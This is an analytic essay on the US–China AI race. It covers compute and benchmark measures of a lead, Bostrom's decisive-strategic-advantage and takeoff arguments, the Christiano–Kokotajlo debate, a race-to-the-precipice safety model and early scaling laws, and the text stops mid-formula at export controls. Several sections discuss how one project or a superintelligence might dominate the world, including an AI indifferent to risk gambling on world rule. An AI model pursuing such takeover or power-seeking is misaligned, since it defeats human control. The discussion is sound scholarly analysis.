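# Cheaper AI models, the US–China race, and the claim that the first to reach superintelligence wins

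## What a lead in AI is and how it is measured

The United States and China are the two main competitors in advanced artificial intelligence (AI). American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build the most capable systems. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are some months behind, mostly with models that anyone can download and that cost far less to use. Politicians and developers often describe this competition as a race. One common claim is that whoever builds superintelligence first gains an advantage that no rival can reverse. Another is that cheap and efficient models, many of them Chinese, make such a lead hard to keep. Both claims depend on what it means to be ahead, which people define in several ways.

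Superintelligence here means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the word in much that way in a 1998 paper, which the Greek news site Reporter.gr quotes in *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*, and researchers have used it since the 1990s for machines that do not yet exist. Since September 2026 the US government has used almost the same term for something much broader, because President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order's definition, which Business Today reproduces in *'AI is like fake news'*, adopts the existing legal meaning of artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. That definition covers even a spam filter.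 Tom's Hardware warned in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* that the change invites confusion. An American official who claims a lead in "super intelligence" may be referring only to today's AI.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but is far from the frontier now. There is no generally agreed line between frontier models and the rest. Under a voluntary US scheme that the German site heise online describes in *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency will test new models against a secret benchmark and decide which count as frontier models.

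Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until it performs well. They then run the finished model to answer users' requests, which is called serving or inference. Both use compute, the processing that chips do. Researchers measure the compute of a training run in arithmetic operations, and GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵. They measure a company's total stock in equivalents of the H100, a data-centre chip from the American designer Nvidia. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Over that year, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers and half for research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs, so a company with more chips can try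 more ideas as well as train larger models.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of capability. The standard example comes from image recognition. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that the cost of training a program to correctly label 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known test set, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The cost fell because the processing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach 93% every nine months.

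Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that runs 10²⁴ operations with a method twice as efficient as last year's has 2 × 10²⁴ operations of effective compute by last year's standard. If the hardware and algorithm trends both hold, a fixed budget buys about 3.6 times as much effective compute each year, or about 160 times as much after four years, which is not far from the 200-fold fall in the ImageNet price. These rates come from image recognition, and language models may not improve at the same pace.

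An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Examples include DeepSeek's V3.2, from China, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from the United States. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American frontier models are not. A developer cannot take weights back after publishing them.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A company might ask a rival's best system a million programming questions, collect the answers, and train a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model gains some of the rival system's skill, and the company doesn't have to repeat the experiments that produced it.

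Export controls are US rules that require a licence to sell advanced chips, or the tools to make them, to certain countries. They affect both what China can buy and what it can make. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The controls limit how Huawei could scale up, and without foreign memory chips its share could be around 1% by 2028.

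### Four ways to be ahead

A lead in AI can be measured as a ratio of compute, and by this measure the United States is far ahead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70%, about fourteen times as much, and Google alone owned around a quarter. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and the computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling may be substantial (one estimate for 2024 is more than 100,000 Nvidia chips), but closing the gap would take millions. A larger problem is that the figures measure ownership rather than use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all of what they use, while Google and Meta use much of theirs for other business. The fourteen-to-one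 ratio therefore compares national stocks of chips and doesn't show how much compute was used for a particular American or Chinese model.

Another way to measure a lead is to compare scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI also estimates the training compute of some models.

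| Model | Developer | Version released | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 136.5 |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | DeepSeek (China) | September 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 144.7 |

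DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 by almost 11 points with about a sixth of the compute. Two years of better algorithms probably explain much of that, though better data or distillation could have contributed too. If the estimate for Grok 4 is roughly right, xAI used about 130 times as much compute to train it as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, but Grok 4 scored less than 3 points higher, and the error ranges of the two scores overlap. Compute doesn't fully determine the ranking among American companies either. GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with perhaps an eighth of the training compute.

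Even a gap of 3 points can matter. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, measured directly by metrics such as error rate, from capabilities, the real problems a model can solve. Performance rises smoothly with compute, but a capability may appear abruptly. Two models a few points apart could therefore differ little in most work while only one has an important capability, such as finding a usable flaw in a bank's software.

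A lead can also be measured as a lag, the time a follower needs to reach a capability the leader has already shown. Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on a given day, finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher, and counts the days between. Scores within one point count as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. Under this method, the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then drops at once. The method also leaves out unreleased models, which limits its use in a debate about who will reach superintelligence first.

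A gap in points does not convert neatly into a lag in months. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gap of 8 points would equal a lag of about seven months. But when Epoch AI compared open-weight models with the closed frontier in 2026, it found an average gap of 8 points and a lag of only four months. The most likely reason is that the frontier moves in jumps. A follower that has just reached the previous top score may be many points behind a new model that is only weeks old.

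The last measure is commercial, and China leads on one version of it. Software developers use the platform OpenRouter to send work to models from many companies. OpenRouter counts that work in tokens, the fragments of text that models process; a million tokens is about 750,000 English words. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled 61.2 trillion tokens on the platform in the week of 7 to 13 September 2026 and American models 21.8 trillion, and adds that the Chinese models were weaker. In the week ending 22 November, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

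The size of the Chinese lead depends on the source. For the week of 5 to 11 October, The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) gives Chinese models 48% of requests and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together 40.3%. For the same week, World Journal's *中國AI大模型海外周調用量 連續24周超越美國稱冠* gives Chinese models 86.7 trillion tokens and American models 19 trillion, out of 172 trillion, which would put the American share at 11%. But the two national totals add up to only 106 trillion, so they probably omit many lower-ranked models. OpenRouter also covers only a small part of the market. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, warned in World Journal that OpenRouter's rankings do not show shares of the whole market.

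More use does not necessarily mean more revenue. The Dong-A Ilbo lists DeepSeek's lowest price at 15 cents per million input tokens, against $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. If every Chinese token in World Journal's count had sold at the first price and every American token at the second, the Chinese companies would have earned about $13 million that week and the American companies about $38 million, on less than a quarter as many tokens. Real prices vary far more than this, but the result is consistent with World Journal's report that overseas revenue has not kept pace with use. So in the autumn of 2026, a newspaper could truthfully report that China was ahead or that it was behind by a factor of fourteen, depending on the measure it used.

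### The two claims and what separates them

In *Donald Trump, delir pe tema inteligenței artificiale*, the Romanian news agency Mediafax quotes Trump's blunt version of the first-mover claim, that whoever wins the AI race wins everything.

1. Superintelligence is feasible soon.
2. Superintelligence confers a decisive advantage.
3. A small lead is enough to obtain that advantage.
4. Therefore, arriving first outweighs other aims.

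Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The technology analyst Dan Wang, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, gives two ways someone might acquire one. A superintelligence might disable an adversary's military command through cyberattacks, or it might improve itself until its owner's scientific lead became insurmountable. The claim that the first to reach superintelligence wins also assumes, without saying so, that whoever builds the system first will be able to control it.

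The efficiency claim is shorter.

1. Each year a given capability needs less compute.
2. The methods that make this possible spread.
3. Therefore, a lead in compute does not secure a lead in capability.

The first premise has good support, at least for image recognition. The inference is weaker, and the model of Pilz and colleagues shows why. Let *i* be the money a developer spends, *H* the function that turns money into compute, and *A* the function that turns compute into performance. Performance is then *A*(*H*(*i*)), and both functions improve with time. This progress has two effects. A given performance becomes cheaper, so more followers can reach it (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance, so the leader moves further ahead (the performance effect).

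If a follower has a tenth of the leader's budget and effective compute per dollar grows 3.6-fold a year, the follower reaches the leader's present performance in about 22 months. In general, the lag in years is log *R* / log *g*, where *R* is the leader's budget divided by the follower's and *g* is the yearly growth factor. By the time the follower catches up to that level, the leader's own budget buys ten times as much effective compute. If both share better methods equally, the lag stays at 22 months for as long as the budget ratio and growth rate hold. The efficiency claim therefore needs something more, such as the follower improving its methods faster than the leader or copying the leader's results through distillation. Performance may also approach a ceiling, as it did with programs that read handwritten digits, where accuracy passed 99% in the early 2000s and further compute improved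 it very little.

The two claims can therefore both be true or both be false. Both would be true if Chinese developers, with a fraction of the chips, matched every American model seven months later, but the last step to superintelligence took only three months and gave its owner immediate control of rival military networks. The follower would then arrive too late. Both would be false if the larger budget kept its owner ahead for decades, but superintelligence, though enormously useful, left other states able to defend themselves. Pilz and colleagues add an intermediate case in which models compete directly with one another, as in financial trading, and even a slight edge may earn most of the reward.

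Wang accepts most of the efficiency claim but doubts the third premise of the first-mover claim. He argues that China is behind, but not by years, and that unless the advantage is immediately decisive, the United States will lose any monopoly on superintelligence as it lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy Institute article, accepts the comparison but notes that while coming first mattered enormously in the Second World War, it is less clear that coming second or third mattered so much in the Cold War. Whether "race" is the right word therefore depends partly on the weapon and partly on whether the present rivalry is more like the Second World War or the Cold War.

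A narrower lead could make AI developers less careful or more careful. A company with a rival one month behind loses a larger share of its lead with each week of safety testing than a company with a rival two years behind, which suggests that fast, low-cost rivals make AI more dangerous. But if rivals are sure to catch up anyway, being first is worth less, and developers have less reason to rush. Which effect is stronger depends on how much developers think they would gain by being first, and on which kind of lead they are watching.

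## The case that the first superintelligence wins outright, 2014 to 2019

The belief that being first would bring an enormous gain is older than the US–China contest. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician on Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, gave the basic reasoning in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

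In the passage Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence*, which appears in an extract on the e-book site Bookmate, Good adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good argued that machines would surpass people, which does not establish that one team's machine would surpass every other team's. Bostrom tried to supply that further step in 2014.

### How a short lag could become a large lead

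Bostrom's argument depends on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. He treats the rate of improvement as optimization power, the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. In *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, the researcher Katja Grace summarised why he expected this rate to rise. At a point Bostrom calls the crossover, much of the effort starts to come from the AI itself, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably fall as well, and he concluded that a fast or medium takeoff was likely, though he couldn't exclude a slow one. Grace called this one of the most controversial arguments in the book and did not think it held.

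Suppose it does hold, and that two projects follow the same path with the second six months behind. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every two weeks after the crossover, the same six-month lag contains 13 doublings, and the leader is about 8,000 times as capable. The number itself means little, because nobody has a unit for measuring capability, but a lag that hardly matters in ordinary times could matter a great deal during a takeoff.

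Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) covers Bostrom's chapter on whether one project would win. Bostrom found that the leaders in earlier technology projects were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. If takeoff lasts a few weeks, a leader with that head start finishes before the next project begins its own takeoff. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. If it lasts somewhere in between, a second project might begin takeoff before the first finishes but still be far inferior when the first reaches superintelligence.

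A leader in that position might have a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate the world if it chose. A project that uses the advantage may create a singleton, Bostrom's word for a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems. A singleton could be a tyranny or a body that stops wars and otherwise leaves people alone.

Bostrom gave reasons on both sides. A leader that is far enough ahead may find it easy to stay there, and AI might solve the problems of loyalty that have limited human conspiracies. But ideas spread, and governments can regulate a project or take its winnings. Bostrom expected that any large power that saw an intelligence explosion coming would want to watch the projects involved and perhaps take control of them. That would be easy with a very large project, but a small one that had been secret from the start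 would be much harder to find. A small team might well finish first if most of the necessary ideas were already published. One of Grace's readers concluded that a government has a reason to join the race instead of stopping it, because nationalising the most successful project is easier than banning all of them.

Not every winner would use its advantage. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to turn a decisive advantage into a singleton. Another comment in the reading group illustrates this with the early Cold War. The United States probably would not have gambled on even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed, but an AI indifferent to risk might take that gamble.

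The same readers argued over whether the American atomic monopoly was a decisive strategic advantage. One suggested that the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly built more. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had just survived the loss of much of its territory and most of its manufacturing. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, no small group inside the bomb project could have. So the historical case closest to Bostrom's definition doesn't clearly meet it, even though the Soviet Union needed four years to catch up.

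### The objection from slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in Grace's discussion that new technologies usually spread, because their owners earn more by selling them widely than by keeping them to themselves. He added that a small group with better technology does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its advantage makes up for its small size. Grace reports his estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That would give it the equivalent of a $10 trillion budget, which Christiano considered only a modest fraction of world output. A thousandfold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

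A reader replied that the team would not need to outproduce the world if it could overpower the armies or steal what others produced. Christiano thought it more likely that a government would seize the assets of an AI company that had grown too strong. He allowed for sudden dominance in one case, where the ability to do AI research abruptly became the main source of power. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could then hold 90% of what mattered, but only if hardly anyone had seen the change coming.

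Christiano's objection is a strong reason to doubt that a start-up could take over the world, but only a weak one to doubt that the United States or China could. A country that already produces a fifth of the world's output needs only a fourfold gain to match the rest of the world combined.

Christiano (2018) returned to the subject in *Takeoff speeds*, arguing that people can more easily build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI before anyone builds superintelligence. That earlier AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as superintelligence would bring. By the time a leader had superintelligence, its rivals would therefore have laboratories, factories and weapons that depended on nearly equal systems. Even this "slow" takeoff would be fast. According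 to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects world output to complete a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes about 23 years.

The objection depends on whether nearly equal intelligence brings nearly equal power. It might not, since chimpanzee brains are only about three times smaller than human brains, yet chimpanzees have nothing like human science or industry. Christiano regarded this as the best argument for a fast takeoff but still thought it weak, because evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI developers will try to make every version useful. He also conceded that nuclear weapons were the biggest historical exception to his rule that worse versions come first and have almost as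 much effect. This exception is awkward because people usually compare superintelligence to nuclear weapons. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

Grace quotes a related argument by the economist Robin Hanson. In nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another, and most large systems depended more on getting many details right. If AI progress consists of many small improvements, a rival is unlikely to miss all of them at once. But Hanson had left the field about twenty years before he wrote this, and one large improvement would be enough to undermine the argument.

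### Kokotajlo's reply and his correction

Supporters of Christiano's view often concluded that a slow takeoff rules out a single winner. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted the slow takeoff but disputed the conclusion. He argued that even if the future resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster, as Christiano's slogan had it, there was at least a 30% chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world.

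Kokotajlo first asked how long a lead had to be to win in the past. He borrowed the Elo ratings used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. Several times in the last 300 years, he claimed, the strongest state would have been 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. One of his examples was Germany in 1939, transported to 1910. Another was that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If 30 years was enough then, and progress speeds up 10 to 100 times, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough in a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo admitted that he was no historian. The 30-year figure is his judgment of some vivid cases, and no great power ever had such a lead over the others.

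He then had to explain how one project could get that far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project can use all public innovations plus its own private ones. Suppose there are 1,000 public innovations, and the leader has 60 private ones while the second-best project has 40. The leader can use 1,060 and the second project 1,040, although outsiders invented nearly everything both use. To be ahead, the leader only needs more private innovations than each rival has. Better tools also speed up research, so the gap in innovations grows.

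Hoarding fails if secrets leak or if the project has to sell its technology to survive. Kokotajlo thought neither pressure would become 10 to 100 times stronger just because research sped up that much. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, had never made a profit when Kokotajlo wrote, and was losing something like a billion dollars a year. As he recalled, England tried to keep the technology of the early Industrial Revolution at home and failed. But England had to guard an entire economy for decades, while an AI company would only have to guard its own staff and computers for a few years.

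The weaker projects could combine against the leader. Kokotajlo expected this to be difficult, since he thought AI progress comes mainly from a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. That second answer preserves his conclusion but makes it much less interesting, because a coalition of half the world's governments is a very different winner from the single company in the original argument.

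Kokotajlo's main scenario also contains an arithmetic error. He imagined that a one-year lead shrinks to six months, and said those six months would be equivalent to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. By his standard of 30 years, a six-month lead would be enough only if progress sped up at least 60-fold.

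Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the projects are like two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them (the lead in ideas) grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public research, it is as if a strong wind behind both cars provided most of the acceleration. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

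The lag formula in the previous section behaves the same way. If shared progress became ten times faster, the 22-month lead in its example would shrink to about two months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. He said his original argument was wrong.

One reader asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas, which grows, rather than the lead in time, which shrinks, and he answered "Maybe". If a few dozen unknown inventions are enough to defeat an army, it does not matter how few months its commanders would have needed to copy them. Another reader pointed out that spying might not speed up as much as research does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help a leader but was not sure it would help enough. He still thought that a company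 with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

The two men also disagreed less than it had seemed. To Kokotajlo's surprise, Christiano, the leading advocate of slow takeoff, agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war with ease, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress sped up. Whether a state could win outright is the question that matters most for the US–China contest, but Christiano had been arguing about companies. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company might take over the US government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, without having to fight it.

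### What a race does to safety

Developers may race for an uncertain prize as long as they believe in it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much care *n* teams would take if the first AI really was going to be transformative. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

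A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ, and the leader is winning with a safety level of *s*.

1. If the follower accepts defeat, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by what a rival's success is worth to the follower.
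2. To win, the follower must make up the gap in capability, so its own safety has to be just below *s* − Δ. It then expects almost *s* − Δ, since it values its own success at 1.
3. Cutting safety pays if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader is therefore secure only if its safety level *s* is at or below Δ/*e*. Above that level, the follower undercuts it, the leader responds by cutting its own safety a little, and so on until the follower has nothing more to gain. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader ends at *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*), the result that Armstrong and colleagues give.

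With *e* = 1 and Δ = 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the gap to 0.15 halves safety to 0.15 and raises the chance of disaster to 85%. A leader whose gap is at least as large as *e* can take every precaution and still win.

Cheap, fast followers would make Δ smaller, but they might also make *e* smaller if developers came to think that finishing second was tolerable. If Δ halves to 0.15 and *e* halves to 0.5, the two changes cancel out and the leader's safety is back at 0.3.

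Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and how much the teams knew. They drew each team's capability at random from the range 0 to *µ*, so a large *µ* means capability matters much more than cutting corners. Teams might know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The chances of disaster below come from putting numbers into their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Range *µ* | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
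|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When everyone's capability is known, this is because the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is *µ*/(*n* + 1), so going from two teams to five cuts it in half. But if teams know only their own capability and ability counts for a lot, as in the last two rows, five teams are safer than two. This is because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

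The three researchers were surprised to find that the race was always safest when teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know where it stands has to weigh the danger of its own AI against a merely average chance of winning, while a team that sees a rival just behind it knows exactly what it would lose by being cautious. Knowing everyone's capability is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, because two strong teams may find themselves nearly level. The third row shows an exception, where public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and the importance of ability are both low.

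It isn't obvious which column describes today's developers. Benchmarks place released American and Chinese models close together, which resembles the public case. But Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers were effectively in the first column, since they knew their own resources well and had little idea how hard AI would be to build. That may still be true of superintelligence. If so, better measurement of who is ahead would make the race more dangerous.

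The model has a single finish line, lets each team choose its level of safety only once, and leaves out government intervention and the possibility that safety work improves a product. Later race models relax some of these assumptions. The model also assumes what Bostrom was trying to prove, that the first AI decides everything. It is mainly useful for showing which quantities matter. *µ* depends mostly on technology, so Armstrong and colleagues suggested directing research towards approaches in which taking risks gains a team little. Teams have more influence over *e*, which they can lower by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging. Secrecy would help in some cases, but it also makes trust harder to build.

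### Talk of a race, and the case for cooperation

Enmity may make a race more dangerous, and so might describing AI development as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) observed that people were increasingly using the language of a race, sometimes in a military context and sometimes more broadly. They accepted that this language reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership in AI. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated the language and the race itself as separate sources of risk. They examined whether either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely, and considered what researchers could do in response.

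The distinction matters because a false story can still have effects. In the model, a team acts on the capability gap and the enmity it perceives. A government that wrongly believes its rival is one month behind will tell its laboratories to hurry, just as it would if the belief were true. A government that says a rival's success would be a catastrophe is in effect announcing a high value of *e*, which gives the rival a reason to be less careful too.

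In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competition between companies doesn't always harm safety, because customers, courts and regulators can punish a company that sells a dangerous product. Companies underinvest in safety when those pressures are too weak to make them answer for all the harm they might cause. Each company may then want the whole industry to be careful, but fear losing business if it is careful alone. Askell and her colleagues treated this as a collective action problem, and thought companies more likely to cooperate if they trusted one another, had little to lose when others broke an agreement, and had little to gain by breaking it themselves. The last condition is the hardest to reconcile with Bostrom's argument, because if the first superintelligence wins outright, a company or country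 that breaks an agreement at the right moment could gain more than any court or regulator could take away.

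## Computing power as a barrier and the first export controls, 2020 to 2024

Armstrong and colleagues gave each team in their race model a capability without explaining where it came from. By 2022, many AI developers thought it came from computing power, because a company that used more of it in training got a better model and could predict roughly how much better. Computing power comes from chips that only a few companies can design or make, so a government could try to control who got it. The United States began doing this with export controls in October 2022.

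### Scaling laws

The developers' confidence rested on scaling laws, formulas that relate a language model's errors to the resources that go into training it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss on text the models had not seen. Loss is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. If a developer divides its budget in the best way between a larger model and more text, the loss is

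*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)⁰·⁰⁵

where *C* is the training compute and *C*₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5%, and ten times the compute would raise this to about 17%. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

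By this formula, even the fourteen-to-one American lead in chips at the end of 2025 would lower the loss by only 12%. People still concluded from the law that compute was decisive, because little else seemed to matter. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of a model's width to its depth 40-fold, the loss changed by less than 3%. The loss followed the same trend over a hundred-million-fold range of compute, with no sign of deviating from it. A small fall in loss could also matter a great deal if it brought one of the abrupt new capabilities that Pilz and colleagues describe.

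Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In line with this advice, developers built larger and larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded that the advice was wrong and that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They attributed the error partly to Kaplan's team using the same training schedule for every model, which made short training runs look less effective than they could be.

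Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a slightly different law:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even for the best possible predictor, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms are the penalties for too small a model and too little text. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so a fixed computing budget limits the product of *N* and *D*, and the developer has to balance the two penalties.

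To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Gopher. It answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher. Because it was a quarter of Gopher's size, Chinchilla was also much cheaper to run. Hoffmann and colleagues compared only these two large runs, but the gap was wide and appeared on nearly every test.

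Chinchilla supports both sides of the argument about compute. According to the same study, training a trillion-parameter model optimally would take about 221 times the compute used for Gopher, which only a very rich developer could afford. But a better training method had produced a large gain with no extra chips, and the method was published for anyone to read.

Both laws are now out of date. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) warns against treating the exponents as universal constants, because they depend on the model and the method. According to work described in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), better data also changes the best balance between parameters and text. The laws cover only the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and developers have since put large amounts of compute into later training and into letting models work for longer on each answer. In 2022, however, the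 laws were the best available guide to what made one model better than another, and they implied that better models would need more chips.

### The first rule and the chips that met it

Three weeks before the first controls, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, announced a change in the aim of US export controls (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Earlier governments had used a "sliding scale", which required staying only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He also said that sanctions had forced Russia's army to use chips from dishwashers, and he took this as a sign that controls could weaken an adversary over time.

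A sliding-scale export limit allows American companies to sell China better chips as the most advanced chips improve. If the limit stays fixed, the gap between the chips China can buy and those American companies can buy grows with every new generation.

The Commerce Department's first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, required licences to send advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China or Macau. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and barred American citizens and residents from helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips unless they had a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security repeated the reasons a year later in the second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It wanted to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance programmes, and argued that advanced AI models could help design weapons of mass destruction,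 guide hypersonic missiles, recognise targets or carry out cyberattacks. This case for controls does not depend on anyone building superintelligence, or on the claim that the first to build it wins.

To decide which chips needed a licence, officials had to measure how powerful a chip was. The measure in the 2023 text, which differs little from the one in the first rule, is total processing performance (TPP):

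TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

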